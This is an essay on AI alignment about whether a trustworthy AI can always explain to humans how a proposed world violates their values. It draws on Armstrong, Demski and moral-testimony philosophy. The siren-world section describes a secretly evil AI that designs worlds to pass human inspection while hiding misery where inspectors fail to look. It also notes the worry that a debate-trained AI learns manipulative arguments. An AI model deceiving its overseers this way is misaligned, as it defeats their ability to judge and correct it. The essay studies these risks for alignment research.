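# Whether an aligned AI can always explain to humans how a world violates their values

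## The question and its setting

An indescribable hellworld is a hypothetical world that is terrible by human values in ways too complex for anyone to explain fully to a human. A common hope in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, is that people could stay safe by inspecting what an AI proposes, with help from other AIs, and rejecting whatever is bad. That hope would fail if a world could be bad in a way that no amount of help would bring people to see. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, raised the problem and answered that such worlds probably can exist, but that an honest AI could always tell people something about what is wrong with them.

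Armstrong put the question most plainly in the comments under the post. A reader with the username avturchin had proposed a candidate hellworld, in which a kind of suffering infinitely worse than anything felt on Earth strikes only animals and people who cannot speak or who forget it afterwards. Such a world would look ordinary from the outside, and might even be this one. Armstrong replied that avturchin had just described it. If people end up in a world W and no honest AI can describe to them how W might be a hellworld, he asked, "is it automatically not a hellworld?"

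Avturchin answered that examples seem useless here, because any example is already an explanation. He was right. Someone who describes a world and says what is wrong with it has shown that people can explain that world's flaw. So nobody can refute Armstrong by producing an example, but this doesn't prove him correct, since unexplainable bad worlds could exist even if nobody can present one. Avturchin compared the problem to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Perhaps some worlds are similarly bad in ways that no AI could explain. Armstrong replied that this was what he feared, and that he was trying to see whether the concept made sense.

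### The setting

The thought experiment has a world W, a powerful AI called A that gives people information about W, and the people who listen.

W may or may not be a hellworld, which Armstrong defines as a world of very low value by human value scales. His example is a world full of simulated people being tortured. The definition depends only on value, so a hellworld could look pleasant, or even irresistible, to anyone who did not examine it closely.

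In a comment under the post, Kaj Sotala separated two cases by whose values the world violates. In the first, the world goes against the values of its own inhabitants, and they suffer. In the second, the inhabitants are content, but people today would find their lives hellish, as many readers do with Huxley's *Brave New World*. Sotala thought the first case fairly easy to detect, given a reasonable definition of suffering, because one can check whether the world contains a great deal of it. He doubted that the second should be called hellish at all, since a shallow but happy world sounded to him like one of low positive value. Armstrong objected that checking for suffering could be impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately obscured it. Sotala agreed, but thought it would still be easier than first working out human values and then testing a world against them.

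The distinction matters more for explaining than for detecting. If the inhabitants of W are in agony, A only needs to say so, because few listeners will ask why agony is bad. It is much harder to explain that something is missing or corrupted in the lives of inhabitants who feel content. Explanations are therefore more likely to fail for worlds of the second kind, provided that some of them are bad enough to count.

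A is on the side of the people. Armstrong lets it be aligned, friendly or corrigible (willing to accept human correction), depending on the argument. He also makes it trustworthy, meaning that it always speaks to people in a way that increases their understanding. This requires more than honesty, because an AI could describe a prison's gardens accurately and at length, never mention the cells, and leave the listener understanding the place less well than before.

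The listeners are ordinary humans who have limited time, think with the concepts they have or can learn, and cannot keep every detail of a universe in mind. Armstrong adds that some descriptions would fundamentally change the values of anyone who listened to them. If a description of W changes a person's values, whether they then like or dislike W is poor evidence about the values they started with.

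### Two claims that are easy to run together

The first claim is that a hellworld can be indescribable. Armstrong argues for it roughly by counting. The set of things that anyone can describe to a human is finite, and the set that anyone can describe without changing the human's values is smaller still. It seems a powerful AI could deliberately build a hellworld whose hellish parts were too complex to describe. There is also no reason to suppose that all indescribable worlds are good.

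That last step rests on the absence of a reason, so the argument makes indescribable hellworlds plausible without proving that any exist. It also depends on what "indescribable" means. Another commenter, Dagon, pointed out that any world is its own best model, and that nobody inside a world could describe all of it. In that sense, the present-day Earth is indescribable, and so is a village. The claim has content only if "indescribable" means that a world's bad features are themselves too complex to describe in full.

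The second claim is the summarisability thesis. Armstrong holds that an aligned and trustworthy AI could give humans a partial account of any hellworld, including the indescribable ones. A partial account is any true statement, short enough for a human, that conveys something of how a world violates human values.

A could always announce "it's an indescribable hellworld". Armstrong mentions this and sets it aside as trivial. The announcement gives no reason, and if it counted as an explanation, the thesis would be true of any world. He thinks A can also say something about which value W violates and how people come to have that value. He argues that human values derive from humans, so a violation that nobody could summarise to them, even roughly, seems to him "almost definitionally impossible".

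The two claims are compatible. No one could describe everything that was bad about a great famine, including each death, each family's choices and what the survivors lived with afterwards, but "Millions of people starved" is still true, short and informative. The counting argument for the first claim is therefore not an argument against the second. A full description must capture one particular combination of bad features, and there are more combinations than descriptions, so some combinations have no full description. But a partial description can apply to any number of worlds, so a finite number of them might be enough. That depends on whether something short and true can be said about every kind of violation, which counting cannot settle.

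Under the summarisability thesis, every hellworld has a partial account, so a world with no possible partial account is not a hellworld. Armstrong's question in the comments is about this contrapositive only if "describe" means "give a partial account". If it means "describe in full", his first claim already answers the question, and the answer is no, because W could be a hellworld even if it could not be described in full.

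Armstrong soon confused the two meanings. About two months later, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he wrote that he had argued "that an indescribable hellworld cannot exist". He had actually rejected that claim, as the original post used the term, and had argued against a hellworld that no one can summarise.

The looser wording then became the standard name. The alignment researcher Abram Demski took up the idea at the end of the following year in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), which calls it the "No Indescribable Hellworld hypothesis" and states it as the assumption that there would always be a way to explain to a human why an option was bad. Readers who see the label first will think Armstrong denied that a world could be too complex to describe.

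Demski's version also requires the explanation to be a "defeater", meaning that it defeats the proposal. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski (2021) says that a bad proposal must be open to an objection that someone can put into words and that would make a human discard it. A partial account need not have that effect. Suppose A tells a listener that W violates something he would come to care about after long reflection, and explains how the reflection would go. If he follows every step and learns something true about W but is unmoved, he has received a partial account that does not defeat the proposal. An argument that establishes the summarisability thesis could therefore leave Demski's hypothesis open.

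In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski writes that the hypothesis "isn't clearly true or false". He still finds it reasonable to conjecture that violations of our values should be possible to explain to us, since it is hard to say what else violating them would mean. He adds that, depending on how one words the assumption, it might protect people only against sufficiently bad options. That restriction fits Armstrong's topic, because a hellworld is by definition an extreme case. The thesis could still hold even if there were no short explanation of what is wrong with a world that is slightly worse than it looks.

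### The siren world

The question builds on a 2014 thought experiment of Armstrong's, in which a superintelligent AI is secretly evil. Its makers have confined it to designing future worlds, showing them to human inspectors, and supplying a plan for bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan runs and the world comes to exist exactly as designed. The confinement forces the AI to carry out all these steps honestly, so it can harm people only through its choice of which worlds to show them.

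The inspectors bring their values, their habits of looking, the measures they use to sum up what they see, and any tests they can devise to find out what is really going on. All of this together is still far simpler than a universe, and in a large universe the inspection misses an enormous amount. So the AI searches for a design that passes the inspection and puts as much misery as possible into everything the inspectors miss. Armstrong called the result a siren world, and imagined falling for one himself. At first it looks strange and rather frightening, with a hint of something worth following up. Following it up, he seems to learn something about the nature of goodness. Every doubt he raises gets a beautiful answer, and he could happily go on looking for years.

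He allowed one exception, for perfect inspection criteria. Those would already contain a complete solution to the problem of what humans value, so there would be little need for an inspection.

Demski concludes that, in general, people cannot look at the whole universe, or even at a sufficient summary of it, although they may care about all of it. This does not contradict the summarisability thesis, which concerns partial accounts that need only convey some of what is wrong. A summary sufficient for judging a universe would have to cover everything in it that matters, good and bad.

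In the siren world, the inspectors fail because they look in the wrong places, and the only party that knows the right ones is working against them. If A were on the inspectors' side, it would also know the right places and would point them out. If the hidden misery consists of simulated people in agony on machines that no inspector thought to examine, A can report it in a sentence. In most siren worlds that come readily to mind, the fault is likewise very hard to find but quite easy to state.

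W may still have had a hostile designer who worked hard to hide what is wrong with it, but the concealment stops mattering once A has seen through it. A designer who expected the inspectors to have such an ally would need a different kind of evil, one that is hard to explain even for a speaker who understands it perfectly and wants to be understood. The designer could only exploit the listeners' limits: how long they can pay attention, which concepts they can grasp, and how much they can hear before their values shift. In 2019, Armstrong asked whether those limits are ever enough to prevent even a rough explanation.

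### What depends on the answer, and what it takes for granted

If the summarisability thesis holds, an AI that argued against proposals, and that people had good reason to trust, could always give them a true argument against a hellworld before they chose it. Armstrong concludes that such an AI could keep people out of hellworlds and presumably steer them toward very good worlds. He writes that "trustworthy debate is FAI complete", borrowing "complete" from the theory of computation (FAI stands for friendly AI). He means that anyone who obtained a corrigible and trustworthy AI of this kind would probably also have solved the problem of friendly AI.

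If the thesis is false, there are some hellworlds that A can tell people violate their values without being able to explain how. People would then have to trust A or ignore it, and inspecting the proposal themselves would not make them any safer.

The question assumes that A is honest, in the strong sense of trustworthy. It also assumes that A is aligned, so A has no wish to steer its listeners anywhere they would not want to go. Finally, it assumes that A is competent, meaning that A knows the relevant facts about W and can work out what human values imply about them. Without competence, the inversion of the thesis would be useless in practice, because an AI that had overlooked a fault in W would be as silent as one that had looked everywhere and found none.

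How to build such an AI is a separate problem, and Armstrong says he is very sceptical of getting corrigible or trustworthy AIs in general. Demski worries that an AI trained simply to argue against options could learn to produce clever arguments that would turn a human against almost anything, and that its trainers would have no independent record of which objections were real.

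## What counts as explaining how a world violates our values

Whether the summarisability thesis is true depends on how much an AI has to tell people for it to count as an explanation. The commenter Dagon asked Armstrong for more formal definitions of "describable" and "summarizable", and noted that "summarizable" could mean two things. If a summary is only a trustworthy valuation, A gives one by reporting that W is terrible, and the thesis depends on whether a trustworthy summariser can exist. If a summary has to be a selection from the full description of W, it may or may not be possible. Dagon also compared summarising with proving. Someone who reads a proof need not trust its author, because she can see from the proof that the theorem holds. Similarly, A would have to find facts about W that let people see for themselves that it is hellish.

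Armstrong did not address the request in the thread. Other kinds of explanation fall between a valuation and a proof, and the more an explanation has to achieve, the harder it is to defend the thesis that an aligned AI can always give one.

### Four accounts of a world without grief

Suppose everyone in W is healthy, sociable and content. Several generations ago, doctors developed a treatment that removes the capacity for grief, and every newborn now receives it. When a man's wife dies, he remembers her kindly, feels no worse than before, and goes out with friends the same evening. Suppose also that human values, properly worked out, rank W very low. Many readers will doubt this, so A needs to explain why W ranks so low.

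A could say only "W is against your values", which is true but gives no reason. The trivial answer that Armstrong sets aside, "it's an indescribable hellworld", adds little. The listener learns that the bad parts are too complex to describe in full, so she can rule out a world whose only fault is something simple, such as mass torture, but she still doesn't know how W is bad.

A provenance account tells the listener where the violated value came from. People's attitudes are inconsistent and incomplete, so some value-fixing procedure has to turn them into a definite set of values, and A can say which step produced this one. For example, A might say, "You don't hold this value today, but you would after a much longer life in which you lost many people. It comes from the step that works out what you would care about with more experience." If the procedure has distinct steps that people can follow,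 this teaches the listener something about her own relation to the value. But if the procedure is one opaque computation, A can say only that it produced the value, which adds almost nothing to the bare verdict that the world violates her values.

In an object-level account, the AI names the violated value and the feature of the world that violates it: "You want people to love one another in a way that makes a death a loss to somebody. The treatment has made that kind of love impossible in W." The listener can then dispute this by asking whether love really requires the capacity to grieve, or whether the widower's kind memories are enough.

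Whether A has given a recognised account depends on the listener as well as the words. A might give the same true object-level account to two people. One, a woman, thinks of her mother's funeral and agrees that the account gives a reason against W. The other, a man who could not work for three years after his son died, thinks about it just as carefully but sees no reason against W, and he would have taken the treatment. Only the woman has received a recognised account, and even she might still prefer W because she thinks other reasons outweigh this one. A recognised account is therefore weaker than the "defeater" that Demski demands.

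*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a scale that is useful for judging when recognition is possible. The paper wants a powerful AI to act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, and it uses "distance" for the difficulty of explaining to someone's present self what she would want under those conditions. At short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it, so a short recognised account is available more or less by definition. At medium distance, she would need extended education and argument before it became obvious in retrospect, so a course of study might produce recognition where a short statement would not. At long distance, her present self would find it incomprehensible, and A may be able to offer only a provenance account, by telling her that the value lies at the end of a certain line of development and what starts her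 along it.

Armstrong promises a provenance account and part of an object-level account, because he does not say that A can always point to the offending feature of W. He also allows that nobody may have settled on a single way of formalising human values. A could then list the plausible formalisations on which W is a hellworld and those on which it isn't. In the grief case, W would do well on formalisations that count only how people feel, and badly on some that count their attachments. A listener who saw the list would know what the disagreement was about, but not yet whether W was bad.

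The definition of a partial account should be restricted to accounts of the violations that make W terrible. Every world violates somebody's values a little. Even in the best world anyone can imagine, a child will still drop an ice cream. "A child in W has dropped an ice cream" is short, true, and about something that went against what a person wanted, but it doesn't explain why W is a hellworld. If statements like this counted as partial accounts, the thesis would be true for a reason as uninformative as the trivial answer.

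### What a verdict without reasons is worth

Philosophers have long argued about what people gain by trusting others on moral questions. In a case from Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral issues. She asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend and doesn't think about it further. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills calls such advice, given without reasons, pure moral testimony. She is unconvinced by arguments that nobody can gain knowledge from it, but she thinks Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

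Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. If q is the reason a moral claim p is true, someone who understands why p judges that p is true and that q is the reason. In the right circumstances, she can also follow another person's explanation of why p, explain it in her own words, conclude p from q, and supply q when given p. She can also draw a similar conclusion from a similar but different reason, and find that reason when given the conclusion.

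The object-level account of the grief world, unlike a verdict alone, lets a listener judge worlds that A never mentioned and work out how to repair the proposal. She might decide that a treatment for homesickness would be a smaller loss, and that a drug adults could take for a month after a funeral would be harmless. She knows how to repair the proposal because she knows what to put back.

On Hills's definition, understanding requires the listener to accept the reason, so an account she does not recognise cannot make her understand. The bereaved father might learn to predict A's verdicts on new worlds very well, much as an atheist can learn what a priest will call a sin. He would still not understand why W is bad, because he would not think it is bad.

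However, people can sometimes use a series of bare verdicts to find what is wrong with a world. Suppose W differs from a world they know to be good in 1,000 separate features, only one of which makes W bad. People could design a world with 500 of W's features and 500 of the good world's, and A's verdict on it would tell them which half contained the fault. By repeating this, they could find the feature in about ten questions without A ever giving a reason. They would still have to work out which value the feature violated. The method fails if W is terrible only because hundreds of features occur together, since A would judge a world with half of them acceptable. It also fails if nobody can list the features, as is likely in an indescribable world.

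On whether people should act on a single bare verdict, Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that nothing is wrong in general with relying on moral testimony, since people do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her cases, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan cannot tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She has good reason to rely on someone else's judgement, because loyalty to her friends may bias her own. In other cases, the adviser is better at drawing the relevant distinction. Sliwa adds that further reflection can make matters worse, because it gives people a chance to rationalise away unwelcome advice.

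That point is especially strong for a world that looks irresistible. If someone designed W to charm its inspectors, they designed it to sway the listener's own reflection, so a plain "don't" from A may protect her better than an invitation to think it over. David Enoch's *Moral Deference* goes further, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so morality sometimes requires them to defer to an expert. That duty would be strong when a whole world is at stake.

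But Sliwa does not recommend believing whatever a reliable adviser says. If a trusted doctor prescribes a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient ought to weigh that advice against everything else she knows. Asking "What makes you think so?" is an easy way to check that the adviser has understood the question and isn't joking. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes a similar case for machines. It argues that people should treat an AI's output as part of their total evidence, and warns that blind deference could leave them relying on systems with hidden errors. If A can give only a bare verdict, the listener has no reasons to check and must rely on her grounds for trusting A.

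A provenance account helps her even if she never learns what the value is. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers moral questions, and argues that what is wrong with using it depends partly on what the user is deferring about. If she trusts someone's superior knowledge of whether animals suffer, there is little to worry about. Asking a priest to weigh up values she already has is somewhat more troubling, and more so if she does not know which values he is using. It is most troubling if she takes on a value that is new to her and does not derive from any value she has. She cannot tell from a bare verdict which of these she is doing, but she can from a provenance account, which shows whether the value is already hers and, if not, how it derives from what she has now.

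Howell also considers deference to oneself. He thinks it would be odd for someone who lost her moral beliefs through amnesia to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong simply because she discovered she used to hold it. He thinks the same about adopting a belief now because one will hold it in the future. So when A says "you would come to think so yourself", the listener learns that she would come to share the verdict, but she still cannot see what is wrong with W.

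Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, argues that forming a moral belief on someone's word is less of a problem than still holding it only on that basis twenty years later. By that standard, people do little wrong if they turn down W in an emergency because A tells them to. But if their descendants let A veto worlds for centuries and never learn why, they will be living by values that none of them has examined. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that people who leave moral decisions to an AI risk letting their own moral faculties atrophy, and that only exposure to correct and convincing reasoning would improve those faculties.

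All of this assumes that reasons make a difference to listeners. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment that found no sign that they did. Participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people, then judged whether pushing him was right. The advice came with or without an argument, and was attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

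Among people who read reasoned advice from ChatGPT, 70 percent approved of pushing the stranger when the advice was in favor, and 27 percent when it was against. When the researchers removed the argument and kept the recommendation, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, which is not a statistically significant change. The moral advisor's advice had about the same effect, with or without the argument. The researchers suggest that people find a dilemma distressing and seize on any advice that gets them out of it.

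The experiment measured whether people complied, not whether reading an argument helped them judge a new case better, which is where Hills would expect understanding to show. The arguments were also weak by current standards, since ChatGPT produced them in December 2022. Still, the result is a warning about recognised accounts, because a listener who rejects W after hearing A's explanation may have done so because of the verdict alone. A better test would be to ask her about several similar worlds and see whether her answers follow the reason A gave.

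### Two senses of "meta level"

Armstrong asks readers to imagine that A cannot summarise a violation "even at the meta level". In context he means that A cannot even say where the violated value came from, since he has just described the procedure that produces our values. But a meta-level summary could also mean telling people that W violates a preference they have about their own values.

Such preferences are common. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow into someone who hates nobody, so he has a desire that he does not want to have. Similarly, many people do not want anyone to change what they care about through deception, drugs, or any other means they would reject if they understood it.

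In the grief world, A could appeal to that wish by saying, "Doctors gave this treatment to infants, who could neither agree nor refuse, and it changed what those people were able to care about. You don't want anyone to change people's values like that." Despite the name, this is an ordinary object-level account, with a value and a feature of the world that violates it. Only the value is at the meta level, because it is about values. In a provenance account, A's explanation is itself at the meta level, because it describes how people came to have a value, whatever that value concerns.

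An appeal to manipulation has a great advantage if W is indescribable. The inhabitants may have become so strange that no human could follow a description of their lives. A can leave that out and describe how someone made them that way, which may be much simpler. The listener also needs no theory of how to work out human values, because she already knows that she doesn't want people to be manipulated.

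Pointing to manipulation will not explain every hellworld. Suppose that adults in W chose the treatment for themselves after long thought, and nobody manipulated them. Their children grew up among people who regarded grief as an illness and freely made the same choice, and this went on for ten generations. If the result is still terrible, A has to find some other explanation. Even where there was manipulation, it may not be what makes the world terrible. A world could be wonderful in every other way and contain one harmless deception that slightly changed somebody's tastes. If the manipulation accounts for little of what is wrong with W, then A has only identified a minor flaw, like the dropped ice cream.

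### Whose values the world has to violate

The grief world is an example of Sotala's second case, in which the inhabitants are contented. People applying his check for suffering would find less of it in W than on Earth. If they relied on that check alone, they would prefer W to an otherwise identical world whose inhabitants could grieve.

Sotala did see one way a contented world could be a hellworld. Someone who regards Huxley's *Brave New World* as a fate worse than death will suffer if forced to live there. It is a hellworld for such people, and a check for suffering would reveal that too. In the grief world, this would apply to any adults whom the doctors treated by force. But their suffering would end with the treatment, and a designer could avoid it by treating only newborns. The check would find nothing wrong with the settled world that follows. It might also miss suffering that a superintelligence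 had hidden, as Armstrong objected.

The thesis has to be about the values of the people A is advising, as they are before anything in W has altered them. Judging W only by the values of those who live in it might seem fairer, but then anyone could turn a terrible world into a good one by altering the inhabitants until they liked it.

Armstrong's wording in the comments complicates this, because he asked what follows if "we end up in world W" and no honest AI can explain what is wrong. Here the listeners live in W. If they have had the treatment, A can still tell them that nobody there loves anyone in a way that makes a death a loss. They might follow every word, repeat it accurately, and see nothing to regret. Sliwa argued in a later article, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's list of abilities cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience to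 moral understanding. People who have never been able to grieve may be an example of why that experience matters.

So the same object-level account could be a recognised account for people deciding whether to create W but not for the people they would become. An AI that can explain a hellworld beforehand may be unable to explain it afterwards in a way its listeners would accept. Anyone who intends to rely on such explanations has to ask for them before deciding.

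### Why nobody can produce an example

Avturchin conceded that giving an example of an unexplainable hellworld explains it, and his own examples support this. He first considered what an evil AI would build. If pain has a maximum intensity, the AI would have to make its worlds complicated and attack many human values at once in the worst combination. If pain has no maximum, it would focus on upgrading brains to feel more pain, and the hell would be very intense but quite simple. Armstrong replied that avturchin had described these hells well enough for people to rule them out.

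His next example, a world of hidden agony, fails in the same way. Its description includes a feature of the world, the agony of beings that cannot speak, and everyone can tell which value that agony violates, so the description amounts to an object-level account.

Yet some things exist although nobody can give an example of them. If people will only ever mention finitely many whole numbers, infinitely many will never be mentioned, but nobody can name one of those without mentioning it. This counting argument shows that such numbers exist without giving an example. No comparable argument is available for worlds that lack even a partial account, because the counting argument about hellworlds concerns only full descriptions.

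The failure of examples is therefore no evidence for the thesis. Someone who proposes an unexplainable hellworld would turn out to have explained it whether or not unexplainable hellworlds exist.

A could present an example, however, because it can point to a world without describing what is wrong with it. Suppose A gives people the complete specification of W, which no human could read in a lifetime, and says, "This is a hellworld, and nothing short enough for you to understand would tell you anything about how it violates your values." A has not explained how W violates their values, so its statement does not contradict itself. There are only finitely many statements short enough for a human to understand, so a sufficiently powerful A could in principle have checked them all. If people had good reason to consider A trustworthy and competent, they would have good reason to think the summarisability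 thesis false.

Armstrong does not count it as an explanation if A tells them only that the violation resists every summary. This is arguably information about the violation, but it is the trivial answer again. His argument is meant to show that an honest A would never be in this position.

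## The argument that a violation must be explainable

Armstrong makes his case for the summarisability thesis in a few sentences. It has four premises:

1. A hellworld is a world that is against our values.
2. Our values are underdefined and changeable, so some value-fixing procedure must settle what they are. Otherwise the word "hellworld" means nothing.
3. A can tell us that W is against our values, describe to some extent the value that W violates, and say which part of the procedure gave us that value.
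4. Someone who learns this partly understands why W is bad.

If all four are true, A can give a partial account of any hellworld. But the third premise already assumes almost all of the conclusion, so it needs separate support. Armstrong supports it with a reductio, which assumes the opposite of a claim and tries to show that the result is absurd. He supposes that W is a hellworld but that A, although superintelligent, cannot indicate even approximately which human values W violates. Since those values derive from us, a violation that nobody could ever summarise to us, even at the meta level, would hardly be a violation of our values.

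A commenter called William_S asked whether A could also always describe how an incorrigible plan is incorrigible. Armstrong replied that it could, given some definition of corrigibility. A could then point to the condition in the definition that the plan fails to meet. Nobody has a comparable definition of human values, so the argument about hellworlds relies on the value-fixing procedure instead.

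### Badness that has nothing to do with us

The first premise follows from Armstrong's definition of a hellworld. Moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone values, may find the definition too narrow. They can imagine a world that A recognises as terrible for reasons unconnected to anything humans care about or would come to care about. Such a world is not a hellworld by Armstrong's definition, so his argument gives no reason to think that A could explain why it is bad, and can reassure only people who fear that the future will go against human values.

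### What settles our values

Armstrong mentions three kinds of value-fixing procedure. One extracts the key values that stay the same while others shift, another combines people's contradictory values into a complete whole, and a third extrapolates, as Yudkowsky's proposal does. These procedures could easily produce conflicting judgments about a world like the one without grief.

"Hellworld" has some meaning even before anybody has chosen a procedure. A world in which everyone is tortured is against our values on any procedure that anyone would seriously propose, just as a man without a single hair is bald wherever one draws the line. But an indescribable world is unlikely to be such a clear case, and the verdict on it may well depend on which procedure A uses.

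One natural procedure is to watch what people do and adopt the simplest explanation in terms of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives an action for every situation. A planner, p, produces this policy from a reward function, R, so p(R) = π. R represents what the person wants, and p contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer R from π. To make this as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer knows π completely and can therefore predict the person perfectly.

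The observer still cannot determine R, because every reward function fits the observed behaviour under some planner. One planner produces that behaviour no matter what the person wants. Suppose a woman usually takes an umbrella when it looks like rain, but sometimes leaves without it. Perhaps she wants to stay dry and is forgetful, or perhaps she wants nothing and acts this way regardless. She might want, at every moment, to do what she does, including leaving the umbrella behind. Or she might want to get soaked, but always plan as if she wanted the opposite.

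Most people would accept the first explanation and dismiss the others, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, seems to justify this choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. An explanation that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does, adds very little to that program and is among the simplest available.

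The explanation that she longs to be soaked reverses both the reward function and the planner. The reversed planner, –p, treats any reward function as its negative, so both pairs produce the same behavior: –p(–R) = p(R) = π. Reversing them takes only a few extra instructions, so a sensible account of what someone wants and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer has the code "0" and every other answer has an enormously long code.

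Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how biased people are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what the chocolate was really worth to a buyer, one would have to subtract the effect of the number from her offer. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and even the order of the questions can change how someone judges her own values.

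The paper concludes that any method of inferring preferences needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is behaviour too. A woman who wanted to get wet but planned as if she wanted the opposite would also tell people that she liked to stay dry. Still, people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

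Armstrong's second premise survives this result, but somebody must supply the procedure with assumptions. Without them, a world full of torture is a hellworld under one explanation of human behaviour and close to ideal under the opposite explanation. A would have to assume something like "People who scream and struggle usually dislike what is happening to them." That is short enough to tell a listener, and a complete provenance account would include it along with the evidence about human behaviour. However, nobody has shown that a full set of assumptions would be short.

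The same problem affects Armstrong's fallback of having A list the plausible formalisations. Without normative assumptions to determine which are plausible, the list would include every formalisation and its opposite. Even the plausible ones could be too numerous to list. If working out what people value involved only 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to correct for a particular bias, there would be more than a million combinations. A would instead have to say which choices make a difference to W.

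Sometimes the choices would affect the explanation without affecting the verdict. Suppose W is a hellworld under every plausible formalisation, under half of them because its inhabitants are lonely and under the rest because they never make anything of their own. A could not say which is *the* reason, because nothing settles the matter. But it could say that W is terrible for one reason or the other, and anyone who heard this would know a good deal about what is wrong with W.

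### Whether the AI can name the violated value

The third premise assumes that there is some particular value for A to name. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a reason to doubt this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that awareness alone has little value, and so does a beautiful object that nobody perceives, but that someone's awareness of the object's beauty has great value.

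A whole can also be worse than its parts. Suppose everyone in W has one excellent day, forgets it overnight, and relives it every day forever. Nobody could find fault with any single day, but many people would be horrified by the whole life. A could easily explain what is wrong with it by saying "Nobody ever does anything new." An organic unity therefore doesn't prevent A from explaining a violation if the relation between the parts is easy to state.

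A verdict is difficult to explain when it depends on a great many relations at once. If the value of a world were the sum of its scores on ten separate values, and W's total were –1,000, then W would score –100 or lower on at least one of them, and A could name that value. If there were a million values, W could reach the same total by scoring –0.001 on each, and none would be worth mentioning. If the scores did not simply add up, then even with only ten values, W could do well on each one considered alone and still be terrible.

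A could say that the fault lies in a combination of parts, none of which the listener would object to on its own. She would then know not to look for a single faulty part, but she would have learned little more than from the trivial answer. A might do better by describing the procedure: "This verdict comes from the step where people judge whole lives, and you have only been looking at days." So it is safer to claim that A can say where a verdict came from than that A can describe the violated value, provided the procedure is not one opaque computation.

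The fourth premise guarantees only partial understanding. Armstrong allows that our values may be indescribable to us now, especially if they are extrapolated. A might then be able to say only, "It is something like fairness, but between things you have no words for." A listener could use this to rule out a world whose only fault was boredom, but she would have almost none of the abilities that Hills requires for understanding why something is wrong.

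### Theories that keep values within our reach

The reductio moves from the claim that our values derive from us to the claim that A can summarise a violation of them to us. This step needs a further premise, because people may be unable to recognise something that comes from them. Three philosophical theories could supply one.

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), asks what it takes for someone to have a reason to act. On the internal view, which he favours, a person has a reason only if the action would serve something in his motivational set, which includes his desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to evaluate things. On the external view, he can have a reason whatever his motivations are. Williams's example is Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers.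 Owen hates everything about military life.

If Owen's family mean that he has an external reason, Williams thinks their claim is probably false or incoherent. A reason for acting must be able to explain why someone acted, and only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally. So if the family were right, Owen could become motivated to enlist by coming to believe them. He would have to reach that belief by deliberating correctly, not by being swept along by their rhetoric. But he has no existing motivation that could lead him, through deliberation, to the new one. If he had one, he would have had an internal reason all along.

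If this is right, any reason we have to reject W must be one we could reach by deliberating from what we already care about, and A could tell us something about that deliberation. Williams accepts that people can have reasons they don't know about, but he says an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if its relevance to their actions is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, we should say only that they would have a reason if they knew it. This helps Armstrong's argument, because a feature of W too remote for A even to hint at might give us no reason to reject W.

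The most serious difficulty with using Williams here is that his theory is about reasons, while a hellworld is defined by its value. Williams allows that we can sensibly say things would be better if someone acted differently, even if that person has no reason to. W could therefore be much worse than the alternatives even if we have no reason to avoid it. Williams also doesn't limit how far deliberation may go, since he sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". A person may be unable to understand what they would care about after a conversion, even if they could come to care about it by deliberating.

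The theory itself is also disputed. It implies that a man who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he doesn't care about his health and no deliberation would make him care. Williams accepts this, but adds that we can rarely know that such a case is real. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls the argument "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations, though he thinks everyone has misunderstood it.

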